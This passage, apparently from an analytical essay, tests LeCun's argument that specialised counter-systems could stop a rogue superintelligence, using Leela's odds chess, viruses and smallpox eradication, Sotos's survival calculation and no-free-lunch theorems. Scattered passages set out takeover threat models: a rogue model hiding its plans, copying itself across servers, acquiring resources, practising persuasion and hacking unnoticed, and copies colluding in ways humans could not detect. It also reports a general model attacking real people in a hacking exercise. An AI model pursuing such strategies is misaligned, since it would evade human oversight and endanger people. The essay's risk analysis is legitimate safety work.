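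*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains that rock-paper-scissors has the same split between safe play and play aimed at a particular opponent. A player who chooses each option with equal probability cannot be beaten on average, but gains nothing from an opponent who always plays rock. A player who always chooses paper would beat that opponent every time, at the risk that the opponent notices and switches to scissors. Leela's odds versions play more like the player who always chooses paper. They avoid exchanges even when this means retreating a piece to a worse square, and they steer towards strange pawn formations that few people have studied.

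Kaufman thought such moves made sense even against a strong engine, because a side that is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent. Being down 9 to 8 is better than being down 5 to 4. He said that the odds versions did far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games, and probably did better against conventional engines too, though by a smaller margin.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) provides the clearest test of the assumption about the opponent. Leela explores possible continuations one at a time, returning most often to the moves that look best for whichever side is to play. The longer it searches, the better the replies it predicts from its opponent. Joshi changed this for the opponent's moves only. After a set number of visits to a position, the program stops adjusting the proportions in which it samples the opponent's replies. The simulated opponent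 therefore keeps making the mistakes of a shallow search, while Leela keeps searching for better moves of its own.

Joshi had both versions play without a queen against the same fixed opponent, with different limits on how many positions they could examine per move:

| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
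| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, 25 times as much computation made the engine play worse. It got better at finding the replies that refuted its traps, so it stopped setting traps that its opponent would often have fallen for. Extra computation helped a great deal with Joshi's search, which also raised the odds versions' online ratings against people by about 150 points.

Training may also have helped by giving the network practice in positions with missing pieces, which it would rarely have seen in normal games. The results against Navara and Liang can't distinguish this effect from that of practising against humanlike opponents. Joshi's comparison is easier to interpret because it concerns only the search.

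Leela could probably improve further. The developers trained it on a general imitation of human play, so it has no information about its particular opponent. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that a later version could learn from a player's past games which mistakes that player tends to make.

### Thinking time and biased samples

Leela's odds versions had played more than a million games by December 2025, mostly online against anyone who wanted to play. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts many of these games by rating, handicap and speed, but warns that they probably make Leela look too strong. People who start winning tend to get bored and stop or switch to a harder setting, while those who are losing keep trying. Leela moves quickly, and many humans copy its pace. The games are unrated and a rematch is always available, so people may also resign too early. In one category, a single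 user had played more than a thousand games. The post's rough guess is that these effects inflated Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points.

The Jerusalem event avoided most of these problems, but 12 of its 17 players at rook odds were aged between 12 and 23. Young players often improve faster than their official ratings, so Leela may have faced stronger opposition than the average rating of 2166 suggests. Leela also lost some half-points because it rates a draw as a good result when it is far behind, and weaker players were often happy to draw by repeating moves.

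Thinking time matters more than any of this. Playing without a rook, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters, but 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. The difference of nearly 600 points is a little more than the roughly 500 that chess players usually expect between those speeds. In January 2025, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight slow games against Leela, which started without a knight. He led 4–3 with one game left, so he could no longer lose the match. He was rated 2473, far below several of the players Leela had decisively beaten in blitz.

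Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, objected in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that blitz results prove nothing, because people make silly mistakes at that speed. Kaufman accepted that Leela would perform several hundred points lower in long games, but said that strong players were hard to recruit for them and that cheating in them was harder to spot. He conceded that when Leela is missing a queen, a human usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose.

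Whittington is right that blitz exaggerates how well Leela would do against a careful person. But blitz may be the better comparison for some real conflicts, because a much faster machine would choose a fast fight if it could. The more of their defence people had prepared in advance, the more likely they would be to have the equivalent of 90 minutes rather than three.

### From the board to a real conflict

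A chess player knows from the first move that there is an opponent, sees all its pieces and knows which moves are legal. As a reader of titotal's post objected, a machine that hid its plans would give people no such warning, and they might not get to use their greater resources until the machine had acquired similar resources of its own.

In chess, a machine can replace missing pieces only by getting a pawn to the far side of the board. Outside chess, it could acquire the means of action it lacked, so its initial handicap might not last. The human side could also become stronger. Leela's opponents had to play alone, and Kaufman refused to pay anyone he suspected of using an engine. With Stockfish choosing their moves, a beginner with an extra queen would beat Leela easily. People facing a rogue machine would have no reason to refuse such help, and this is by far the best argument from chess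 for taking LeCun's counter-system seriously. The argument depends on having a helper that is nearly as strong as the opponent and does what it is told.

An advantage is also worth less to people who don't know how to use it. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. Humans have studied chess for centuries but have never fought a superintelligence, so their armies, power stations and money might be worth less in that conflict than a simple count would suggest.

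Practice might help either side. Many of the human successes came after a long run of defeats. For example, titotal needed about 50 games to win one with an extra rook, and both of Nakamura's wins when Leela played without a rook came near the end of the match. A society that lost its first serious conflict with a machine might not get a second. But Leela's skill at odds games also came from practice, in about 200,000 training games according to Joshi, and a machine could not practise a war against humanity that many times. It could practise the smaller skills it would need, such as persuading people and breaking into computers, because those attempts take few resources and many of the failures would go unnoticed.

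Finally, Leela is a specialised system. It cannot bribe Nakamura or tamper with his clock, and its strength comes from a game with exact rules and a clear result. A superintelligence would have more options, but it might not be as far ahead of people in every kind of conflict as Leela is in chess. The games therefore support LeCun's claim that greater skill does not guarantee victory, but they don't show how large an advantage would keep people safe. Even in chess, titotal's estimate of a queen's value looked reasonable until volunteers trained an engine to play without one.

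## What viruses show about intelligence and killing

Unlike a chess player, a virus has no skill in the ordinary sense, yet it sometimes kills a person. LeCun used this example to argue that something simple could disable a superintelligent machine. If the AI is the virus instead, the analogy suggests that a machine could kill people without being more intelligent than they are. Yampolskiy makes a milder version of this point, that an AI only has to be better than humans in a few strategic domains to be dangerous.

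Both conclusions can be true, and both rest on the fact that an attacker may need far less intelligence than its victim has. That fact makes rogue machines easier to stop, but it also makes people easier to kill, so it is no reason to feel safer overall.

LeCun's version also assumes that the machine has something like a body, which one failure can kill as a stopped heart kills a person. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that a rogue model would quickly copy itself to other servers. Stopping it might mean taking down large parts of the internet. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined that option and another crude one, an electromagnetic pulse set off high in the atmosphere to damage electronics over a wide area. Either would also hurt the people under threat, who depend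 on the same networks and electronics.

But copies would share the same flaws. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, suggested that malicious software spreading from machine to machine might fairly easily destroy a civilisation of networked machines, since designed programs would probably be less varied than living things. This is almost a literal version of LeCun's virus. Somebody would still have to find a suitable flaw before the machine found and repaired it.

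### Is a virus unintelligent?

A virus has no intelligence by Zador and LeCun's definition, because it cannot learn. It is a set of genes in a protective shell, with no brain or senses. It drifts until it meets a cell it fits, and the cell's machinery then makes copies of it.

Viruses are nevertheless very good at infecting their hosts, and a distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) helps explain why. The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. Most living things are more like the bottle cap. A plant, for example, follows rules that evolution has already selected. People can also search for new plans of their own, which lets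 them do things that are completely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. The paper offers the comparison with evolution only as a loose analogy, but it is good enough to group the virus with the plant and the bottle cap, as the product of a search it doesn't carry out itself.

In the virus's case, the search was natural selection. Copying errors produce variants, and the ones that spread better leave more descendants, even if nobody understands why they spread better. Suppose one virus in a million has a change that gives it 10% more descendants per generation. The ratio of the new type to the old grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so the two are equally common after about 145 generations.

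LeCun was therefore right that a virus is extremely stupid, but it is well adapted to human cells because it evolved through an enormous number of trials on living hosts. Nobody has had a comparable number of attempts at disabling a superintelligent machine. People would have to make up for the missing trials by understanding the machine, or practise on weaker machines and hope the results carried over. A falling rock might have been a better example for LeCun, since it can kill a person without having been shaped by selection.

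Sotos gives the snake as an example between the two. Snakes have small brains and can choose when to strike, but they know nothing about the chemistry of their venom, which selection also produced. Sotos concludes that intellect is not everything. WHO's *Snakebite envenoming* (2023) estimates that snakes bite 5.4 million people a year and kill about 81,000 to 138,000, or roughly 2 in every 100 of those bitten.

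The snake is a weaker example than it looks. The World Health Organization (WHO) describes antivenom as highly effective and most of the deaths as entirely preventable. The victims are mainly farmers and children in poor rural areas, where clinics are far away and antivenom is scarce, expensive or made for the wrong snakes. Human intelligence has largely solved snakebite, but the solution has not reached the people who need it. A machine in Sotos's vulnerability window would be in a similar position, because it would have a plan but still be waiting for what the plan needs.

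### Killing a person, controlling a person, defeating a species

Killing a person is the easiest of these three things, and viruses do it often. Their ability to control people is much more limited. A virus can make somebody cough, and rabies can make an animal bite, but no virus can get its victim to hand over a password, hire a contractor or vote for a law. A virus's effects on behaviour are fixed, so it cannot adjust them as its needs change.

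Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would be hard for an AI to cause human extinction. RAND's 2025 study, which The Sociable quotes, considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering. It concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of the three scenarios unless somebody was deliberately trying to cause it, and that even then they would have to overcome significant constraints. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI would take control first, after which killing people would be easy and the AI could take as long as it liked.

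Neither side's argument gives much support to extending the virus example from one person to humanity, because each makes extinction depend on something a virus can't do. RAND argues that extinction in these scenarios requires an actor that pursues it and gets around obstacles, while the Observatory argues that it requires control.

Smallpox shows how much harm a virus can do without intelligence. According to Our World in Data's *Smallpox*, its marks appear on Egyptian mummies more than 3,000 years old, the severe form killed about 30% of the people known to have caught it, and an estimated 300 million people died of it in the twentieth century. *Smallpox* (Small, 2011) reports that over 80% of the native population of the Americas died after the disease arrived there. Other diseases and conquest contributed to that collapse, but a virus can clearly help destroy a society.

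People eventually eradicated smallpox. By the year 1000, people in India and China had noticed that survivors did not catch it again, and they began giving children what they hoped would be a mild case. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner showed that infection with cowpox, a much safer disease, also protected people against smallpox. WHO began an intensified eradication programme in 1967. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, and in 1980 the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated.

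Foege (1998), in *Confronting emerging infections*, admitted that the people running the programme did not know how to eradicate smallpox when they started. At first they tried to vaccinate nearly everyone. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* reports that a 1969 survey in Central Java found that over 95% of the 23 million inhabitants had been vaccinated. The region still recorded more than 1,700 cases that year, almost all among people the vaccinators had missed. The programme increasingly turned to finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it.

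Donald Henderson, who led the programme, describes its work in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013). About 80% of the vaccine intended for the programme in 1967 was seriously substandard, so his team arranged independent testing and wrote a manual for the laboratories. A new forked needle used a quarter of the usual dose, and vaccinators could learn to use it in 15 minutes. In India, where reports of outbreaks arrived too late, 130,000 health workers went from house to house looking for cases. In Indonesia, staff showed schoolchildren a picture of the rash and asked who had it, because children aged 8 to 12 knew almost everything that happened in their villages.

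Human intelligence defeated smallpox mainly by allowing people to pool what they learned over centuries, which didn't require a single brilliant mind. This fits Patel's (2026) argument in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get many people to work together. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

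The smallpox eradication campaign also had some luck. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* lists several properties that made the virus an easy target: it infected only humans, it could not lie dormant in the body, its rash was easy to recognise, and one dose of vaccine gave long-lasting protection. Campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had already failed, and smallpox is still the only human disease ever eradicated.

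This history poses a problem for LeCun's version of the analogy, in which people stand for the superintelligent machine. The virus killed individuals for thousands of years, but people eventually understood it and wiped it out. A machine that lost some of its copies to a simple attack might likewise study the attack and make sure it never worked again, perhaps in days rather than centuries. LeCun's attack would have to destroy the machine completely before it could learn from the attack.

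### The body's own counter-system

Most people who catch a virus recover without understanding it, because they have an immune system. The immune system is the closest natural equivalent to LeCun's counter-system, since its main function is to defend the body.

The body's first defences respond within hours to features that many microbes share. Its more specialised defences depend on white blood cells called B cells, each of which carries a receptor on its surface. The body makes these receptors by shuffling pieces of genes at random, so the cells carry an immense variety of receptors before an invader arrives. When a receptor happens to fit part of an invader, that cell multiplies. Its descendants mutate slightly, and those that fit better multiply more. These cells then release antibodies, proteins that stick to that target and to little else.

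The process resembles the evolution of the virus, with random variation followed by selection, but it takes place inside one body over days or weeks. Afterwards, some of the successful cells remain as memory cells, which is why people who survived smallpox hardly ever caught it again.

The delay can be fatal. An infection that doubled every eight hours would grow about two-million-fold if the body took a week to produce the right antibodies, but only 64-fold if memory cells let it respond in two days. Vaccination produces those memory cells without a dangerous first infection.

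The immune system fails in other ways too. HIV attacks some of the cells that coordinate the immune response. In autoimmune diseases, the immune system damages the body's own tissues, and in allergies it reacts to harmless things such as pollen.

LeCun could fairly cite the immune system as proof that a specialised defence can work without much intelligence, but it doesn't support his claim that such a defence always wins. Smallpox killed around 30% of the people it infected, even though their immune systems could draw on the resources of the whole body.

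Each antibody is useless against most invaders. The immune system as a whole is specialised in defence, but it is general within that task because it can produce antibodies against a virus that did not exist a year earlier. A fixed set of antibodies would soon become obsolete. The immune system is therefore better evidence for a general process that produces specialised defences than for building one specialised defence in advance.

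Vaccination shows the same pattern on a larger scale. People used their general intelligence to work out what to expose the immune system to, and the immune system then made the antibodies. Together they eradicated smallpox, which neither had done alone.

### Savant software and Sotos's calculation

Sotos argues in his 2021 paper that if things can be lethal with little intelligence, a malicious person with a "savant" may be a nearer danger than a superintelligence. A savant is software that greatly exceeds human performance in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The person provides the aim and the general intelligence, and the savant provides the skill the person lacks. Together they could do much of what people fear from a superintelligence. Sotos worries most about biotechnology, where the knowledge needed to cure diseases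 can also help someone cause them.

He adds that savants must come first, because a superintelligence has to excel in virtually every domain, including the dangerous ones. This does not quite follow, because a general system could acquire a dangerous skill alongside many others, without anyone building a separate program for it. Mythos 5, which attacked real people and organisations in AISI's hacking exercise, was a general model rather than a dedicated hacking tool.

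Sotos also tries to calculate how much risk a superintelligence would add. Suppose *N* people are able to end civilisation, and each has the same probability *P* of doing so in any year. The chance that none of them does it in a given year is (1 − *P*)^*N*, and the chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ny*). Setting this equal to a half gives the median survival time, in years:

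*M* = ln 0.5 / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*)) ≈ 0.693 / (*N* × *P*)

In his main example, 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, which gives a median survival time of 231 years. Counting a superintelligence as one more such person shortens that by 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is only 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. The reduction shrinks roughly with the square of the number of people who could end civilisation, so one more matters less when there are already many.

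Sotos knows that a superintelligence might be far more dangerous than a person. In a harsher case he gives it a 5% chance per year of ending civilisation, which makes it equivalent to 50,000 people. He does not work out the new median for his 3,000 people, but his formula gives about 13 years. The table compares these cases with one in which the 3,000 people are not independent:

| Who could end civilisation | Median survival |
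|---|---:|
| 3,000 people acting independently | 231 years |
| The same, plus one more person | 28 days less |
| 30,000 people acting independently | 23 years |
| 3,000 people, plus a superintelligence equivalent to 50,000 | 13 years |
| 3,000 people who all act together or not at all | 693,000 years |

The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion that superintelligence is unimportant depends on the value of *P*. The 3,000 people together have about a 0.3% chance per year of ending civilisation. If a superintelligence has a higher chance than that, it is more dangerous than all of them combined. Sotos replies that 50,000 capable humans are more immediate and more likely than a machine that wants to kill everybody. This is a judgement about the future that his formula cannot support. The one-in-a-million figure is also an assumption, and he thinks it is probably too low.

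The last row of the table shows how much the risk depends on whether people act independently. Real people fall somewhere between full independence and always acting together, since they copy, provoke and restrain one another. Copies of a single AI would probably be much closer to always acting together, because they would think alike. In Sotos's model this would make them safer, because a thousand copies that always made the same choice would add no more risk than one.

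That odd result follows from the model's assumption that any one of the *N* can end civilisation alone, so cooperation makes no difference. A reader of Patel's essay objected that thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue their goals together in ways that humans would find hard to prevent or even detect. Such cooperation would raise *P* itself, and could let a group succeed even if no member had any chance alone.

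A superintelligence would also change the risk from everyone else. If it taught enough people to raise *N* from 3,000 to 30,000, the median would fall by 208 years, far more than 28 days. Savant software could do the same, as Sotos fears. A helpful machine could instead improve people's defences, which Sotos's 2017 paper treats as a reduction in *N*. He expects defence to lag behind attack even with savants on both sides, because living things are harder to repair than to damage, and a defender has to prepare for every attack while an attacker needs only one.

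Suppose people take his advice and make dangerous technology so secure that only 30 people could misuse it, each still with a one-in-a-million chance. The median would rise to about 23,000 years, but adding a superintelligence with a 5% yearly chance would bring it down to about 14. Reducing the human danger would therefore make the machine a larger share of the total danger, unless the same safeguards also stopped it, as Sotos hopes.

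### What the analogy can and cannot prove

Viruses, snakes and falling rocks can all kill people, so intelligence is not necessary for killing. These examples do not show how much intelligence helps, however, so it could still give a large advantage.

Measuring the advantage of intelligence would require comparing victims, or attackers, that differ in intelligence. Sotos mentions a rough natural comparison between victims, a single fungus that has caused the extinction of numerous amphibian species. Frogs have immune systems, as people do, but no frog could find out what was killing the others and organise a response. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues more generally that intelligence is the "one trick" that "cured smallpox and built airplanes", grew wheat and tamed fire. Nobody had a cure while smallpox was still spreading,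 however. People eradicated it by preventing infections, which took even more foresight.

The comparison between frogs and humans does not isolate the effect of intelligence, since humans also have hands, language and a much larger range. Smallpox, for its part, could not change its behaviour when the vaccinators arrived. The last obstacles Henderson describes came from people: a civil war in Ethiopia, and officials in Somalia who refused to report cases until they had become epidemics. An attacker as lethal as smallpox that could deliberately hide its cases would have been much harder to eradicate.

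## Are specialised systems better than general ones?

LeCun's case for a counter-system depends on his claim that specialised machines always beat general ones. A single counterexample would refute that claim, but building a counter-system could still be justified if specialised machines usually win. It therefore matters how often they win and at what kinds of task.

One version of the rule is true almost by definition. If a general system were prevented from doing anything except playing chess, it would become a specialised chess system that plays exactly as well as before, so the best possible specialist can't be worse than the best possible general system. This doesn't help LeCun much, because the restricted system would still contain all its general abilities and need just as much computing power to run. He needs the claim that, among machines people actually build, one made for a single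 task will beat a general rival with similar computing power.

### Trained for one task, or limited to one task

Stockfish is specialised in both purpose and ability. Its programmers built it to play chess, and it can't do anything else. But a system with a specialised purpose can have other abilities, as when a language model given extra training for a programming contest can still write a letter. Training on a single narrow task can also produce a wide range of abilities. Companies begin training a language model by having it predict the next word of a text, and predicting all kinds of text well takes some knowledge of grammar, arithmetic, history and human motives.

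A counter-system has a specialised purpose but might need broad abilities. A bodyguard has one job but still has to drive, read a crowd and follow a conversation. So although narrow programs beat general ones at chess, this is weak evidence that a counter-system with narrow abilities would succeed.

### The no free lunch theorem

LeCun bases part of his argument on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, he cites them to argue that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. He concludes that a completely general intelligence is impossible.

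The simplest version of the theorem concerns a program that learns to label things from examples. Suppose there are three objects, A, B and C, each labeled 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labelings. The program gets the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. The table compares a program that always predicts that C has the same label as B with one that always predicts the opposite label.

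| A, B, C | Guess that C matches B | Guess that C differs from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 0, 1, 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 0, 1, 1 | Right | Wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 1, 1, 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 1, 1, 1 | Right | Wrong |

Each program is right in four of the eight cases, and a cleverer program could not do better. For any given labels of A and B, C is 0 in one possible labeling and 1 in the other, so any guess about C is right in exactly one of the two.

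Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that if every labeling of a set of objects is equally likely, a program choosing among *k* labels is wrong on unseen objects (*k* − 1)/*k* of the time, however many objects there are and however many examples it has seen. With ten labels, that is 90% of the time.

An AI could not escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them, though Yampolskiy suggests it could. A program that looked at A and B and picked one of the two strategies in the table would still be right in exactly four cases out of eight, because choosing a strategy is part of how it makes its guess.

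The theorem applies to specialists too. Averaged over all possible problems, a program designed for medical images does no better than one designed for anything else, or than random guessing. LeCun can fairly conclude from the theorem that a program has to make assumptions to learn, and that it does well only on problems that fit those assumptions. This rules out a program that is best at everything, but it does not show that a specialist will beat a general system at a task that fits the assumptions of both.

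### Real tasks are not a random sample

Lattimore and Hutter argue that the weakness is the assumption that all labelings are equally likely. Under that assumption, a green sky tomorrow is as likely as a blue one, even if people have seen a blue sky every day for 1,000 years. Past experience would be useless in such a world, so nobody could learn anything.

A small change to the example with three objects gives one program an advantage. Suppose all three labels are the same 60% of the time, and the other six labelings are equally likely. The program that guesses that C matches B is then right about 73% of the time, and the other program only 27%. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that all labelings are equally likely.

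Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems have this kind of regularity and share much of it. They measure regularity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A very short program can produce a million 1s, but the results of a million coin tosses usually need one about as long as the list itself. At most 1 in 512 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten or more binary digits. A random sample of all possible problems would therefore be almost entirely noise, whereas real data sets usually compress well.

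Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether a network designed for one kind of data could learn patterns in another. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, arranged the numbers as if they were pixels, and trained image-recognition networks on them. These networks are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which did not suit these tables. The networks still learned patterns that held for new data, and the researchers proved limits on how badly they would do. In a separate test, untrained language models favoured simple sequences over complicated ones.

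The experiments support the idea that one kind of learner can be useful for many tasks. But they don't show that an image network was the best choice for predicting airline delays, and a program designed for such tables might well have done better. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some program does better than chance when simple problems are more likely, but they call this result "extremely weak". The theory is therefore compatible with both useful general systems and better specialists.

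### General or universal

LeCun's critics say he is attacking a kind of generality that nobody needs. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, so they could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data.

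Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory. Under real limits, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and they feel general because they can't see what they are missing. The researchers give the example of Magnus Carlsen. He seems brilliant at chess because everyone compares him with other humans, who are all bad at it by a computer's standards.

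Hassabis had already replied to the chess example by pointing out that humans invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747. His point seems more relevant to a contest between machines than the chess example does. Stockfish would beat Carlsen, but people wrote Stockfish, and no chess program has invented a game or built an aeroplane.

Much of this disagreement is about words. A system can have general intelligence, in the sense of being able to perform or learn a wide range of tasks, without being perfect or able to do every computable task. Goldfeder and colleagues want a system that can quickly learn to exceed humans at anything humans do, and at other useful tasks. They call this "superhuman adaptable intelligence" rather than general intelligence, but it would be general in the ordinary sense. LeCun also told Manyika that he had no doubt machines would eventually be as intelligent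 as humans in all domains. His objection to the word "general" is therefore no reason to think that a rogue machine would have narrow abilities.

### Limited resources and competing tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues make a more practical argument for specialised systems. A system with a fixed amount of energy can use it all on a few tasks or spread it over many. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the energy available for each approaches zero.

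The calculation assumes that what a system learns for one task is no use for another. Suppose a network has room for 100 units of knowledge and has to learn ten tasks. If the tasks have nothing in common, each gets 10 units, and a specialist with 100 has ten times as much for its one task. But suppose 80 units are useful for all ten tasks. The network can then use 80 units for what the tasks share and 2 for each task, which gives it 82 relevant units for every task. The specialist is still ahead, but by much less, and a general system with enough extra capacity would overtake it.

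Training that improves a network at one task may also make it worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. LeCun told Manyika that a laboratory with few measurements could start with a model trained on data from many sources and then adjust it for one experiment. Much of the specialised model's skill would then come from its general training.

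Many large models send each input to only some of their internal parts, known as experts. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as evidence that even general models do best by specialising internally. A small test gives some reason for caution. Ananda Kumar (2026), in *ALPHA-KITTEN*, trained card-playing programs with six experts each. Combining the two experts chosen for each decision led to a different move from using the top one alone in only 1.3% to 2.7% of decisions, because the two usually agreed. These programs are much smaller than language models, but the result shows that dividing a network into experts does not guarantee that the experts have usefully different skills.

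Goldfeder and colleagues' main practical example is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind built it for this one task, and it was far more accurate than earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would not match a protein specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by using a separate part of itself for proteins. A general machine with a good enough protein module would meet that condition. The earlier methods that AlphaFold outperformed were also specialised, so its success is better evidence that a well-designed specialist is valuable than that general systems are weak. LeCun himself told Manyika that he hoped more generic scientific models would follow.

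### What computer chips add

The gains from specialisation are easier to measure in hardware. *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (Hameed et al., 2010) compared a general processor with a circuit designed only to compress high-definition video. The dedicated circuit used about 500 times less energy for the same work. Improvements that would help many kinds of program cut the general processor's energy use about sevenfold, so most of the difference came from designing the circuit for one job.

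Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip designed for the multiplications that neural networks use, is a less extreme case. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi et al., 2017) reports that it ran Google's networks about 15 to 30 times faster than the ordinary processors and graphics chips of its time, and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt.

These figures make LeCun's condition of matched resources harder to interpret, because two machines with the same electricity supply could do vastly different amounts of useful work. A counter-system might have a large advantage if its job could be built into a circuit, as video compression can. But a circuit is hard to change once it's made, and an opponent could look for a method it doesn't handle.

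TPUs also help general systems. A large language model and a program that only recognises faces both use the same kind of multiplication, so a chip can be specialised while the AI running on it is general. TPUs would therefore give a counter-system no advantage over a rogue machine that also had them.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training programs by trial and error), made the best-known argument for generality in AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first. Later those programs stopped improving, and simpler methods that could use more computing power overtook them.

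In chess, the program that defeated Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching a vast number of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to teach computers how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs full of knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. In image recognition, networks that learned from examples replaced programs that looked for edges and other features people had chosen.

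However, the 1997 program, IBM's Deep Blue, combined its search with a complex set of handwritten rules for judging positions, as Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) note in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. Chess programs have since moved in the direction Sutton described. AlphaZero learned to judge positions by playing against itself, and Stockfish later replaced its handwritten rules with a neural network.

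Goldfeder and colleagues say they agree with Sutton's bitter lesson. In their view, it shows that knowledge of a subject becomes less useful as computing power grows, but this doesn't mean that concentrating on one subject does too. Engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein model, but the model will still benefit from working only on proteins.

Sutton's essay is about general methods, and none of its four examples compares a general system with a specialised one. A general method can produce a narrow system. DeepMind used the same learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate AlphaZero network for each.

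The essay still contains a warning for anyone planning a counter-system. A specialised system that relies on its designers' knowledge may win at first but lose later to a general system with more computing power. LeCun's condition that both systems have equal resources excludes that case, but nobody could guarantee that a rogue machine would have no more resources than the counter-system.

### Specialists at chess and cards

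Specialised systems beat general ones most clearly in chess. General language models still play worse than strong humans, who in turn lose to the best chess engines. In December 2025, *LLM CHESS* (2025) reported that only one of the models it tested, OpenAI's o3, played better than the average chess.com user, who has a rating of 611.

General models have improved quickly since then. A hobbyist leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, rates o3 at 1334 and the best language model of November 2026, a version of Google's Gemini 4, at 2243. The Gemini rating is based on only 13 games, so the true value could easily be 200 points higher or lower. Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 1867 after 11 games. Eubos, a chess engine with a fixed rating of 2357, has won 63 games on the site, drawn one and lost none. Either most of its opponents were much weaker than the best models,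 or the models' ratings are too high.

General models also differ far more at chess than they seem to in everyday use. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), leading models from five companies played 40 games against each of the others, without outside tools. Gemini 3 Pro was rated 1,089 points above Claude Opus 4.5, enough for an expected score of more than 99% against it. Both were among the most capable general models of their time, so general ability is a poor guide to skill at a particular task.

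Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton University built a specialised chess program, QUEEN, by connecting a small general-purpose language model to a narrow chess network from Leela Chess Zero, the project behind the odds engines that beat grandmasters. They first trained the connection by asking simple questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check. The program then repeatedly examined the positions that would follow its best moves, combined what it found into an explanation, and learned from the result. After seven rounds of this, its rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster on the site Lichess.

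| System | Type | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---:|
| QUEEN | Language model joined to a chess network | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General | 1822 |
| C1-4B | Language model trained for chess | Lost every game |

The researchers estimate that QUEEN had about a thousandth as many adjustable numbers as the general models, so it won with far fewer resources than LeCun's condition allows. The ratings are rough, because each system played only 32 games, all against eight chess engines. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating on Chessbenchllm is only 1587, almost 500 points lower than the one Bhaskar and colleagues report. But QUEEN also led on a test of 1,000 chess puzzles, choosing a sound first move in 91.6% of them, compared with 82.5% for Gemini and 81.9% for Sol.

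The last row of the table shows that specialised systems are not always better than general ones. Other researchers had trained C1-4B to play and explain chess, but it lost all 32 games and found a sound first move in only 43.2% of the puzzles. Training for a task does not help enough if the method is poor or the system lacks something it needs. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed the chess network from an early version of QUEEN, that version also lost every game. C1-4B is also far smaller than the general models that outplayed it, so its failure does not show how well a specialised system with the same resources would play.

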